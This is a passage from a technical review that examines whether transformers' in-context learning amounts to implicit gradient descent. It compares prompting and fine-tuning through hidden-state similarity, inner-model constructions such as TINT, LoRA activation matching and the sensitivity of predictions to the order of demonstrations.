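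The cap left the uncorrected SimAOU on Subj at 0.35, so very large gradients may explain part of the gain on that measure but don't seem to explain all of it. A large change in a lower layer alters the input to every layer above, and in a network with softmaxes, the direction of the final change can depend on its size. Deutch and colleagues regard the borrowed learning rates as a handicap for their method. That claim would be easier to judge if they had matched the size of the updates in each layer.

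The comparison by layer doesn't clearly show that layer causality explains the gain either. If it did, the layer-causal version's advantage should be largest near the bottom, where ordinary descent relies on errors from the most distant layers, and almost disappear at the top. On SimAOU, the layer-causal version scored higher in most layers and lower in the last one, but it also scored lower in layers 1 and 3. On SimAM-delta, it was ahead in most of the first half of the network, while ordinary descent was well ahead in layers 12 to 17. From layer 18 on, both scores declined together. Deutch and colleagues could not tell whether the result in the middle layers reflects a real advantage of ordinary descent or the crudeness of their algorithm.

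One might suppose that layer-causal descent is just a cheap approximation of ordinary descent and scores well for that reason. To check, Deutch and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the two procedures' own changes to the attention scores, using one random seed per task. It was only about 0.1 to 0.2 on most datasets. They show that one procedure's similarity to prompting splits into two parts:

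similarity of A to prompting = (similarity of A to B) × (similarity of B to prompting) + the rest

Ordinary and layer-causal descent have a cosine similarity of 0.15, so prompting's similarity of 0.267 to ordinary descent would account for only 0.15 × 0.267, or about 0.04, of its layer-causal score of 0.336. Prompting therefore modestly resembles both procedures, although they hardly resemble each other. If these averages were typical of a single attention head, the two fine-tuning directions together would cover only about 16% of the squared length of the prompting change.

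Layer-causal descent, a simple alternative to ordinary fine-tuning, resembles in-context learning more closely on most of the same measures. This counts against treating the similarity to ordinary fine-tuning as a sign of a shared algorithm. But it is only weak evidence that models carry out layer-causal descent, because that procedure trains every layer to predict the answers in the demonstrations, and prompting also makes those answers more likely.

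Deutch and colleagues say they did not consider whether a model could implement their procedure efficiently. To compute its own error, a layer would need probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which would require it to have something close to its own copy of the output matrix.

### Greedy layer-wise descent

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), the group that had converted prompts into weights, reached a similar idea from theory in a workshop paper, *In-Context Learning Behaves as a Greedy Layer-Wise Gradient Descent Algorithm*. They argue that in-context learning in one linearised attention layer is equivalent to one gradient step on a specific dataset. With several layers, they find that it resembles a greedy algorithm, which updates each layer for its own objective instead of for the final output. They also extend the argument to models in which tokens attend only to earlier ones, a restriction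 that they say many comparisons with gradient descent leave out.

Greedy training is an old method for ordinary networks, though for a long time it was not very successful. According to *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2018), researchers tried building supervised networks greedily as early as 1965, on very simple problems. In 2007, others used greedy training to set a network's initial weights before training all the layers together, but could not show that the supervised version helped.

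Chen and colleagues' abstract describes theoretical results and no experiments. They present it as a strength that their single-layer result, unlike the hand-built constructions, needs no extra assumptions about the model's weights. But like the dual form, a result that holds for any weights can't show that pretraining has produced a learner.

### A backward pass inside a forward pass

Layer causality rules out a backward pass through the model's own layers but allows one through a smaller model represented inside it. The larger model's lower layers can run the small model forwards, its middle layers can compute the gradients and its upper layers can run the updated small model, so all the information still travels upwards.

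In *Trainable Transformer in Transformer*, Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues (2023) built a network of this kind, called TINT. It has fewer than 2 billion parameters and can fine-tune an inner language model of 125 million parameters during a single forward pass. They estimate that earlier constructions would have needed trillions of parameters for a far simpler inner model.

TINT can't change its own weights while it runs, so the inner model's weights have to be in TINT's activations. Panigrahi and colleagues supply them as extra vectors placed before the text, which TINT's attention layers can attend to. To save space, TINT approximates the gradients. It ignores how a change would affect the inner model's attention scores, and it updates only the value matrices in the attention layers. Each further training step makes TINT deeper, so the experiments used at most three steps.

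Panigrahi and colleagues tested TINT with OPT-125M, a small language model, as the inner model. These are average accuracies on seven classification tasks, in per cent:

| Model | No demonstrations | 32 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 68.6 | 50.5 |
| OPT-125M, actually fine-tuned | 73.2 | 74.6 |
| TINT with OPT-125M inside | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| OPT-1.3B | 57.5 | 75.3 |

In the column without demonstrations, fine-tuning and TINT both used the query's text as training data. TINT roughly matched fine-tuning in both columns, so the approximate gradients work. The first row also shows that prompting and fine-tuning can have opposite effects on a pretrained model. Putting 32 demonstrations in OPT-125M's prompt lowered its accuracy considerably, while fine-tuning on demonstrations raised it.

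Panigrahi and colleagues find it intriguing that TINT performed about as well on average as OPT-1.3B, an ordinary language model of similar size, and suggest that one might understand existing models as simulating smaller ones. But the two models' scores differed widely on some tasks. With 32 demonstrations, OPT-1.3B scored 89.8% on SST-2 and TINT scored 73.7%, while on Subj, TINT scored 82.3% and OPT-1.3B scored 74.2%.

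Unlike GPT models, TINT also lets the tokens used for training attend to later tokens, because the loss at each position depends on the token that follows. A regression prompt doesn't need this if the answer's token attends back to its input. But backpropagation through an inner model's attention also sends errors from later tokens to earlier ones, which can't receive them in a GPT model. GPT models also don't have a small model's weights placed before the prompt, so pretraining would have to produce those weights some other way.

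Depth also limits how many gradient steps a transformer can simulate in one forward pass. *In-Context Deep Learning via Transformer Models* gives a construction that simulates L gradient steps on an N-layer network with (2N + 4)L transformer layers. With 24 layers, that allows three steps on a two-layer network or one step on a ten-layer network, though more efficient constructions may exist. Chen, Ganti and colleagues show in *Chain-of-Thought Gradient Descent* that a transformer can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, since each token it writes re-enters at the bottom layer. The comparisons between prompting and fine-tuning don't allow intermediate steps, because they examine the model's answer or hidden states directly after the query.

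These constructions show that a transformer could train a model inside itself, but Panigrahi and colleagues concede that their insights into existing pretrained models "are limited". They did not search a pretrained model's hidden states for an inner model's weights, or for an updated copy of those weights in higher layers. Deutch and colleagues can't rule out that language models work this way, but think it much more likely that training produces something simpler.

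## Direct comparison of hidden states after prompting and after fine-tuning

Dai et al. and Deutch et al. fine-tuned GPT models of at most 2.7 billion parameters, with one step per demonstration. Later studies examined the internals of newer models and mostly fine-tuned for much longer. They used LoRA, which keeps the pretrained matrices fixed and trains a small low-rank addition to each. They also found that prompting and fine-tuning change a model differently, but they disagree about where in the network the difference is.

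### Attention outputs in Qwen3 and Llama 3.2

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), in *IA2*, fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on 2 to 16 examples until the loss on a small held-out set stopped falling. They compared each fine-tuned model with the original model given the same examples in its prompt, computing the cosine similarity between the two models' outputs from every attention layer at the answer tokens.

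The outputs were fairly similar near the first and last layers and diverged in the middle. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the outer layers mostly process tokens one by one, while the middle layers process the demonstrations as a whole. A simpler explanation for the last layers is that both models are about to give the same answer.

Like Dai and colleagues' SimAM, this measure does not subtract the zero-shot values, so the shared starting point should push the similarity up. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found that the cosine between a model's hidden states before and after fine-tuning stays very high, even when a sparse autoencoder shows that the features have changed a lot. A low score in the middle layers is therefore more surprising than a high one would be.

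A low score can mean that the two processes push the outputs in different directions. As with SimAM, it can also mean that both push the same way but one moves the outputs much further. Subtracting the zero-shot output first, as the corrected SimAOU does, would distinguish these cases.

### Training a model to match its prompted activations

Mishra and colleagues then asked whether fine-tuning improves if the model first learns to imitate its own prompted state. Their method, IA2 (short for "ICL Activation Alignment"), comes before ordinary fine-tuning and works like this:

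1. Take the input of one training example as the query, put the other examples in front of it as demonstrations, and let the model answer.
2. Record the output of every attention layer at the answer tokens.
3. Remove the demonstrations but keep the query and the model's answer. Train the LoRA weights to minimise the squared difference between the new attention outputs and the recorded ones.

After this matching stage, they fine-tune the model on the correct answers as usual. The procedure needs no extra data. With four examples, each recorded prompt contains three demonstrations.

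The table gives results for Qwen3-4B with four examples. The first number is accuracy in per cent, and the number in brackets is the calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident but right only 70% of the time has an error of 0.20.

| Dataset | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Matching only | Matching, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
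| SST-2 | 85.4 (0.13) | 65.2 (0.22) | 82.7 (0.28) | 90.4 (0.06) |
| Financial news sentiment | 63.6 (0.12) | 67.4 (0.31) | 63.1 (0.24) | 78.7 (0.16) |
| Science questions | 87.7 (0.07) | 88.3 (0.07) | 90.4 (0.09) | 91.7 (0.05) |
| StrategyQA | 66.0 (0.07) | 52.4 (0.29) | 62.2 (0.16) | 62.4 (0.29) |
| AG News | 30.0 (0.13) | 27.9 (0.52) | 24.0 (0.11) | 31.8 (0.35) |

On SST-2, matching alone came close to the accuracy of prompting, and the two stages together exceeded it. The results of ordinary fine-tuning varied widely on this task, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points across five sets of examples.

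The effect on calibration is less consistent. On SST-2, matching alone left the model worse calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning did, and the error fell to 0.06 only after the second stage. The low error on AG News means little because accuracy was at chance, and a model that guesses among four categories is perfectly calibrated if it gives each one 25%. Still, when Mishra and colleagues plotted their models together (without AG News), those with attention outputs closer to the prompted model's tended to be better calibrated, although the most similar models were not the most accurate.

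These results suggest that the prompted model has something that the correct answers alone don't provide. On SST-2 the target is a single digit, 0 or 1, and the four examples have to establish which digit means "positive". A model can fit four digits in many ways, some of them unrelated to sentiment. The prompted model mostly finds the right one, and its attention outputs provide thousands of training targets per layer. If prompting were gradient descent on the four examples, actual gradient descent on them should find much the same solution, and copying the prompted activations first should add little.

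The missing information can sometimes be recovered from the prompted model's outputs alone. Mishra and colleagues also trained models on the prompted model's output probabilities, without matching any internal activations. With Llama 3.2 1B and eight SST-2 examples, this gave 55.9% accuracy, compared with 64.9% for matching attention outputs and 77.0% for prompting. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the instruction-tuned version of the model reached 36.1% with output probabilities, 29.3% with matching and 34.6% with prompting, using four examples. The outputs apparently carry enough information on GSM8K because a worked maths solution has many tokens, each with its own probabilities.

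The experiment shows that gradient descent on the answers in the demonstrations often doesn't produce the effect of a prompt. It doesn't rule out gradient descent in general, because matching is itself gradient descent on the model's weights.

In Qwen3-4B, prompting remained more accurate than fine-tuning on maths. With two examples, GSM8K accuracy was 81.2% with prompting, 65.2% with fine-tuning and 74.6% with both stages. With eight examples, it was 77.2%, 73.5% and 76.0%. Two examples in the prompt raised accuracy from 56.4% zero-shot, and adding more did not help, which looks more like recognising a familiar kind of problem than fitting examples. Mishra and colleagues suspect that Qwen needs so few demonstrations because it was trained on science and maths.

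The matched models also shared a weakness of prompting. When the demonstrations had four answer choices and the queries had eight, prompting performed worse as the number of demonstrations grew, and so did the models trained only by matching. This makes it more plausible that matching transfers how the prompted model works, rather than only providing better training data.

Mishra and colleagues also measured how much the LoRA weight changes from different training methods overlap, with each change covering eight directions. The directions from ordinary fine-tuning had almost no overlap with those from either of the other methods, whereas the directions from two-stage training and from matching alone overlapped by about 39%. They conclude that fine-tuning alone practically can't reach the directions that matching finds.

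This goes further than the evidence allows. The two-stage models start fine-tuning from the matched weights, so they inherit some of the overlap. Near-zero overlap is also expected between unrelated sets of directions, since two random sets of eight in a 2,000-dimensional space overlap by only 8/2,000, or 0.4%. Two ordinary fine-tuning runs with different random starting weights might overlap just as little. The accuracy results are better evidence that matching adds something.

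### Shared and input-specific changes

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, did subtract the base model's hidden states. They studied 18 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. For each input x and each layer, they split the change in the hidden state into its average over all inputs and the remainder:

h_adapted(x) − h_base(x) = shared part + input-specific part(x)

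For example, suppose an adaptation changes the hidden state by (3, 1) for one input and by (3, −1) for another. The shared part is (3, 0), and the input-specific parts are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each change has a squared length of 10, of which the shared part accounts for 9, or 90%.

LoRA shifted the hidden states of all inputs in nearly the same direction. On 17 tasks, the part of the shift shared across inputs made up 83% of its squared length on average. When Gröger and colleagues replaced everything LoRA adds with its average over inputs, the models kept 85% of the gain in accuracy.

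They then compared LoRA with four demonstrations in the prompt. The tests included "traits", such as answering in French or like a pirate, and "transformations", such as returning the last word of the input. They scored each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Traits: demonstrations | Traits: LoRA | Transformations: demonstrations | Transformations: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over the base model | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
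| Gain kept with only the shared part | 64% | 87% | 46% | 89% |
| Gain kept without the shared part | −25% | 43% | −2% | 62% |

Prompting depends more than LoRA fine-tuning on changes to the hidden states that are specific to the input. On four standard tasks, including SST-2 and AG News, the part of the change shared across inputs was enough on its own to keep 42% of the gain from demonstrations and 83% of the gain from LoRA. With 16 demonstrations instead of four, the figure for prompting was 41%.

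The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Without their shared part, the demonstrations no longer helped at all. But subtracting a random vector of the same length also left only 15% of the gain on traits and 14% on transformations. Much of the damage may therefore come from disturbing the hidden states in any direction.

Gröger and colleagues also found that the shared part under prompting was nearly orthogonal to the shared part under LoRA. On the standard tasks, the median cosine between them was between 0.00 and 0.02 in every tenth of the network. The total changes in the hidden states, however, grew more similar through the network, and their median cosine rose from 0.00 in the first tenth to 0.74 in the last. They conclude that prompting and LoRA produce similar behaviour in different ways.

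The near-orthogonality is less informative than it sounds because the two shared parts are different quantities. LoRA's is the vector it adds at one layer, while prompting's is the average change accumulated over all the layers so far. Suppose two identical processes each add one vector per layer, and these vectors are equal in length and perpendicular to one another. At layer 25, the cosine between the vector one process has just added and the total the other has accumulated would be only 1/√25, or 0.2.

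The comparison of total changes avoids this problem. It still shows no alignment in the early layers, so prompting and fine-tuning do seem to differ there. The alignment in the late layers is weak evidence of a common mechanism, because adding the same vectors for every input also produces considerable alignment with prompting. Gröger and colleagues tested this with models that add only one fixed vector per layer, either trained directly or taken from LoRA. Between 80% and 90% of the way through the network, the resulting changes had cosines of 0.43 to 0.53 with the changes from prompting on traits and transformations.

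The data used for prompting and fine-tuning also differed greatly. For the traits and transformations, Gröger and colleagues trained LoRA on 160 answers for 300 steps, while the prompt contained four demonstrations. On the standard tasks, LoRA never saw the demonstrations in training. Their experiment compares two ways of adapting a model but doesn't test whether prompting resembles fine-tuning on the same examples. The change from prompting may also include effects of having more text before the query, which no fine-tuning run would reproduce. A control prompt with unrelated demonstrations could remove those effects.

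### How questions cluster in each layer

Earlier evidence for a difference came from how hidden states are arranged. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark with 57 subjects. They compared models given five demonstrations in the prompt with models fine-tuned to about the same accuracy.

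At each layer, they clustered the hidden states of each question's last token and checked whether the clusters matched the questions' subjects or the answer letters (A to D). They measured the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for no relation.

| Model | Match with subjects, early layers, five demonstrations | Match with answers, late layers, five demonstrations | Match with answers, late layers, fine-tuned |
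|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.82 | below 0.05 | about 0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | below 0.05 | about 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.72 | 0.35 to 0.40 | about 0.45 |

In the zero-shot setting, the match with subjects was below about 0.27, and the early layers of the fine-tuned models looked much like the zero-shot ones. Prompting therefore mainly reorganised the early layers by subject, while fine-tuning mainly reorganised the late layers by answer.

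With prompting, the early layers' hidden states may cluster by subject simply because prompts on the same subject shared most of their text. Doimo and colleagues took the demonstrations from a part of MMLU with only five questions per subject. If each prompt used demonstrations from the query's own subject, as is usual for MMLU, all questions on a subject followed the same five demonstrations. The fine-tuned models saw no demonstrations at test time, so shared demonstrations could not have made their hidden states cluster.

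This doesn't explain the difference in the late layers. However, the largest Llama 3 model's late layers were organised in much the same way after prompting and after fine-tuning. Doimo and colleagues suggest that the two become more alike as models get larger and more accurate, so the late-layer difference in the 8-billion-parameter model may not appear in the much larger models that people now use.

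Whether prompting or fine-tuning gives hidden states a higher intrinsic dimension can depend on the set-up. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways in which the states vary between questions. In Llama 3 8B, Doimo and colleagues found that it peaked at 14 zero-shot, 16.5 with five demonstrations and 21 after fine-tuning. Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, found the opposite order across four models and eight datasets, including Llama 3 8B on MMLU. Prompts with at least five demonstrations gave a higher dimension than LoRA training on 1,000 examples. The two teams used different estimators and fine-tuning runs. The length of a run can matter, since Janapati and Ji found that the dimension sometimes fell early in fine-tuning and generally rose later.

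### How many steps to compare with

A defender of the gradient descent account could object that long fine-tuning runs are the wrong comparison. In the toy theory, each layer performs about one gradient step, so a model with L layers can approximate L steps, as the review *Context Collapse* (2026) notes. If implicit descent takes only one or a few steps, we shouldn't expect it to resemble fine-tuning to convergence.

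The objection is reasonable, because the first step can point in quite a different direction from the whole run. Take a model with two weights, a and b, which both start at 0, and the loss

½ [10(a − 1)² + (b − 1)²]

The first step is proportional to (10, 1), because the loss is much steeper in a. At convergence both weights are 1, so the total change is (1, 1). The angle between the two changes is about 39 degrees, and it can be much larger in a model with many weights.

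Doimo and colleagues compared checkpoints from their fine-tuning runs with the zero-shot model and found that the hidden states moved further from it as training went on, especially in the second half of the network. Comparing the hidden states after prompting with only the final checkpoint could therefore miss a similarity that existed earlier in training.

However, Deutch and colleagues used short fine-tuning runs on their GPT model, and the corrected similarity was still only about 0.1. At least in that model, stopping early is not enough to make fine-tuning resemble prompting.

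A single explicit gradient step also achieves much less than a prompt. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, tested this with Llama 3.2 1B on SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages. The model answered 87.7% of the questions correctly with the passage in the prompt, and 47.3% when it was instead trained on the passage for one gradient step.

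Zhang and colleagues then trained the starting weights so that one gradient step on a passage would let the model answer questions about it. This raised accuracy to 58.6%, closing 28% of the gap. A version that restricted the step to LoRA weights reached 72.0%. The ability barely carried over between datasets. Training it on Wikipedia text and then fine-tuning for SQuAD gave 47.8%, almost the same as without that training.

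So after ordinary pretraining, one gradient step could not replace a prompt in this model, and even training the model for that purpose only partly succeeded. But learning facts from a passage is different from picking up a task from demonstrations. A single step might work better when it only has to steer the model towards a task it can already do.

A better test would fine-tune a model on the demonstrations in the prompt, save a checkpoint after every step, and compare each checkpoint's change in hidden states with the change from prompting. If the objection is right, the similarity should peak early, and the peak should be clearly higher than for fine-tuning on demonstrations of another task.

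Another problem with the objection is that it takes its step count from the sub-model version of the account. Under that version, fine-tuning the whole model is the wrong comparison at any number of steps. A defender of the strong version would need another reason to expect only a few steps.

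## Sensitivity to the order of the demonstrations

Comparisons of hidden states depend on choices such as the layer, the similarity measure and the number of training steps. Shen and colleagues propose a test that needs only the model's outputs. They reorder the demonstrations in the prompt and check whether the output changes. Full-batch gradient descent gives the same result whatever the order of the demonstrations, so if the output changes, prompting can't be equivalent to it.

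### Why equivalent procedures have equal order effects

Let M(Θ; text) be the output of a model with weights Θ. A learning procedure starts from the pretrained weights Θ₀, trains on a list of demonstrations S and ends with new weights Θ_S. In these symbols, Shen and colleagues' condition for equivalence is

M(Θ₀; S, x) = M(Θ_S; x)

for all demonstrations and every query x in the task. The left side is the prompted model's output, and the right side is the trained model's output without demonstrations.

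Their theorem says that an equivalent procedure must be exactly as sensitive to order as prompting is. Let S′ contain the same demonstrations as S in another order. The definition also gives M(Θ₀; S′, x) = M(Θ_S′; x), and subtracting this from the first equation proves the theorem:

M(Θ₀; S, x) − M(Θ₀; S′, x) = M(Θ_S; x) − M(Θ_S′; x)

In full-batch descent, each gradient is an average over all the examples, so Θ_S and Θ_S′ are the same and the right side is zero. If reordering the examples changes the prompted model's output on even one query, the equivalence is therefore false. The same proof works for full-batch descent on a small model inside the network.

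The theorem also applies to least squares, ridge regression and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give the same result whatever the order of the demonstrations, so prompting can't be exactly equivalent to them either. Exact equivalence would also fail if a transformer carried out full-batch gradient descent with small errors that depended on position. To judge a weaker claim, we need to know how large the order effects are.

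### How much order matters

Order had a large effect on accuracy in early GPT models. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four SST-2 examples. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, which is chance. Using more examples raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation. Larger models were more stable on some tasks. For the largest GPT-3 model, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.6 points on SST-2 but 7.3 on Subj. These figures also include variation between sets of examples.

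The bad orders mostly made the model give one label far too often. No order was good in general. The best orders for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model had almost no relation to those for the largest GPT-3 model.

Average effects are smaller in newer models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 15 models, with ten sets of demonstrations per dataset and ten orders per set. The standard deviation of accuracy across orders averaged 2.0 points, but it varied a lot between models and datasets:

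| Model | AG News | DBPedia | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | 8.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3.8 | 6.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

On DBPedia, where the model sorts texts into 14 categories, Llama 3 8B's accuracy averaged 32.6% over 128 orders of the demonstrations and reached 64.3% with the best order.

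Accuracy can also hide order effects. If a new order corrects 20 answers and makes 20 others wrong, accuracy stays the same, but the theorem applies to each output separately. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, therefore counted how many answers changed when they shuffled the demonstrations. On every dataset, shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed less than half as many answers as shuffling ten. This may be partly because the models were also more accurate with 1,000 demonstrations, and so had fewer borderline answers that shuffling could change.

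Some orders reduce performance even in long prompts. When Bertsch and colleagues grouped 1,169 demonstrations by label, a version of Llama 2 scored 25.7 points lower on a dataset with 151 labels.

### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Shen and colleagues measured how the order of demonstrations affects in-context learning and fine-tuning, using LLaMA-7B and eight AGNews demonstrations in ten random orders. They calculated the standard deviation of each vocabulary token's probability across the ten orders, then combined these values into one score. In-context learning was much more sensitive to order than fine-tuning with gradient descent, sequential gradient descent or Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. They found the same pattern with Qwen-7B and GPT-J, and when they fine-tuned only part of the model. It also held with training batches of one, two or four demonstrations,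 where order can affect fine-tuning too.

However, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 passes through the data, evaluating the model every 20 passes, while Dai and colleagues fine-tuned for only one. Order should matter less after many passes, because a model with billions of weights can fit eight labels almost perfectly, and its gradients on them then become very small. Shen and colleagues did find that the order sensitivity of fine-tuning fell as training went on. Their experiment shows that prompting differs from long fine-tuning runs, but it doesn't show how prompting compares with a single pass.

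The score is computed from probabilities, so it may also make fine-tuned models look less sensitive to order than they are. Suppose reordering moves a fine-tuned model's log-odds for a label from 4 to 6, and a prompted model's from −1 to 1. Both shifts are 2, but the first raises the probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%, while the second raises it from 27% to 73%. A model that has become overconfident through long training will therefore have a low score even if order still affects its log-odds. Comparing log-odds would avoid this problem.

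### Training on one example at a time

Deutch and colleagues reply that the mismatch concerns only full-batch descent, and that sequential descent, which Dai and colleagues used, easily avoids it.

The reply is correct, but how much order matters in sequential descent depends on the learning rate η. Take two examples, A and B, with gradients g_A and g_B at the starting weights. Let H_A and H_B be the second derivatives of their losses, which measure how fast the gradients change as the weights move. A step on A moves the weights by −ηg_A, so the gradient on B becomes about g_B − ηH_B g_A. After both steps, the weights have moved by

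−ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

In the other order, the last term is η²H_A g_B. Swapping the examples therefore changes the result by about

η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Suppose a model has one weight θ, which starts at 0, and the learning rate η is 0.1. Example A has the loss (θ − 1)²/2, and example B has the loss (2θ)²/2. At the start, their gradients are −1 and 0, and their second derivatives are 1 and 4. If A comes first, θ moves to 0.1, where the gradient on B is 0.4, so the second step lowers θ to 0.06. If B comes first, θ stays at 0 and then moves to 0.1. The final θ is therefore 0.04 lower when A comes first, which matches the formula's value of 0.01 × (4 × (−1) − 1 × 0) = −0.04.

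With half the learning rate, the two results are 0.04 and 0.05. The weight moves about half as far, but the gap between the results is only a quarter as large. So with small steps, sequential descent is almost as insensitive to order as full-batch descent. In Dai and colleagues' smaller model, the learning rate was 400 times as high for AGNews as for SST-2, so order may have mattered much more in fine-tuning on AGNews. Neither they nor Deutch and colleagues report how much order mattered.

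Li and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with small steps. Replacing the demonstrations changes the gradients, which has an effect proportional to η, whereas reordering them has an effect proportional to η². If the steps were small, the choice of examples should therefore matter much more than their order, but the standard deviation was 2.25 points across sets of examples and 1.97 across orders. The comparison isn't conclusive, since different examples of the same task may have similar gradients, but it suggests that any implicit steps would have to be large.

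*In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports a more extreme case. One corrective demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it was placed just before the query, despite seven demonstrations that pointed the other way, but it had no effect when placed first. In sequential descent with learning rate η, if all examples have the same second derivative h, the first of eight counts (1 − ηh)⁷ times as much as the last. With ηh = 0.01, the first counts 93% as much. For it to count only 1% as much, ηh would have to be about 0.48, so each step would remove nearly half of the remaining error on its example. A smaller imbalance might be enough to produce the reported result, because accuracy measures only whether an answer has flipped.

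Sequential descent could explain why grouping demonstrations by label hurts performance, since training on one label at a time tends to undo what the model learned about earlier ones. Bertsch and colleagues instead suggest that a demonstration is more useful when the model reads it close to demonstrations with other labels. If sequential descent were responsible, the model's wrong answers should be biased towards the labels at the end of the prompt.

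Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Batch-ICL*, also compare prompting to training with a batch size of one. Each demonstration's keys and values depend on the demonstrations before it, much as each training step depends on the steps before it. To remove this dependence, they ran the model separately on each demonstration, paired with only the query. They then averaged the attention outputs at one layer and inserted the average into a zero-shot run. The resulting predictions can't depend on the order of the demonstrations, and they were often more accurate. With Llama 2 7B, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 58.7% on SST-2 and from 53.0% to 65.2% on RTE, a test of whether one text implies another.

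These gains are weak evidence for implicit gradient descent, because averaging several noisy outputs can help regardless of the mechanism that produced them. Bertsch and colleagues found that long prompts worked nearly as well when each demonstration could attend only to nearby text and only the query could attend to all the demonstrations. This makes a long chain of dependent steps less plausible, though neighbouring demonstrations could still affect one another.

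### Positional bias

Order effects could also come from attention that favours certain positions. Suppose a model takes one full-batch step but multiplies the gradient of the first demonstration by a₁ and that of the second by a₂. Swapping A and B then changes the result by

η(a₂ − a₁)(g_A − g_B)

With weights of 0.8 and 1.2, the earlier example ends at 0.08 if A comes first and at 0.12 if B comes first. The difference is 0.04, the same as in sequential descent. An otherwise gradient-like process could therefore be sensitive to order without taking its steps in sequence.

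The two explanations make different predictions when the examples agree. Take the one-weight model trained on (1, 2) and (2, 4), which both fit w = 2. In sequential descent with a learning rate of 0.1, w ends at 0.92 in either order. With the positional weights, it ends at 1.12 if (1, 2) comes first and at 0.88 if (2, 4) does. (With several weights, order can matter in sequential descent even when one solution fits every example.)

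*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that the attention heads that read the demonstrations in Qwen3-4B favour later ones. Their scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 from the first position to the last, which makes the attention weight about 1.6 to 2.3 times as large, other things being equal. Other heads, which the paper calls "brakes", counteract this bias. With 24 of them disabled, the model preferred whichever label came last. With the brakes intact, reordering twelve demonstrations did not change the model's average preference for the right answer, but on half of the prompts it changed the odds by a factor of at least 2.7 (more than 1 on a log scale). Position might also matter in the heads that form function vectors, which *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) describes as roughly weighted sums over the demonstrations.

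None of this shows that the process is gradient descent, because a model that looks up stored examples could have the same positional bias. A defender of the account who can choose the positional weights freely can also fit many order effects after the fact. A fairer test would average the prompted model's changes over many orders, so that each demonstration appears equally often in each position, and compare the result with full-batch fine-tuning. If positional bias were the only difference, the averaged changes should be much closer to those from fine-tuning than the changes from a single order are.

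Order can also matter in the sub-model version without positional bias. Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, analysed a transformer with hand-chosen weights on linear regression. It converged to the least-squares solution when all the demonstrations could attend to each other. But when each could attend only to earlier ones, as in GPT models, it followed a form of sequential gradient descent and could miss the best solution even with unlimited examples. Shen and colleagues' argument against the sub-model version therefore applies only to full-batch descent. They acknowledge that Akyürek and colleagues' construction processes one example at a time, and use their own measurements to argue against sequential descent.

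### The same problem for Bayesian accounts

A rival family of theories describes in-context learning as Bayesian inference. On this view, the model starts with a prior probability for each of many possible tasks and updates these probabilities on the demonstrations:

P(task | demonstrations) ∝ P(task) × P(d₁ | task) × P(d₂ | task) × …

An exact Bayesian learner that treats the demonstrations as independent examples of one task multiplies their likelihoods. The product is the same in any order, so the learner must give the same answer however the demonstrations are arranged. Statisticians call data exchangeable when their joint probability does not depend on their order.

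Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. If a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior sees 50 binary digits, 15 of them ones, it predicts that the next digit will be a one with probability 16/52, or about 31%. If it first generates 25 more digits from its own predictions, its prediction for the following digit must still average about 31%, because the digits it generated contain no new information about the source.

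Falck and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. With 50 observed digits and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, but GPT-4 fell outside it in two of the three settings. With 100 generated digits, more models fell outside the range. When the data were numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task in ordinary language about symptoms and diseases. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

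*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) replies that such failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction but not a close approximation. A defender of implicit gradient descent can say the same about full-batch descent, so order effects alone give little reason to prefer either theory. A Bayesian learner could also be right to treat order as informative. Language models learn from ordinary text, where recent sentences often predict what comes next better than earlier ones do, and nothing in a prompt guarantees that its examples are exchangeable.

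## Accuracy, output probabilities and generalisation from the same examples

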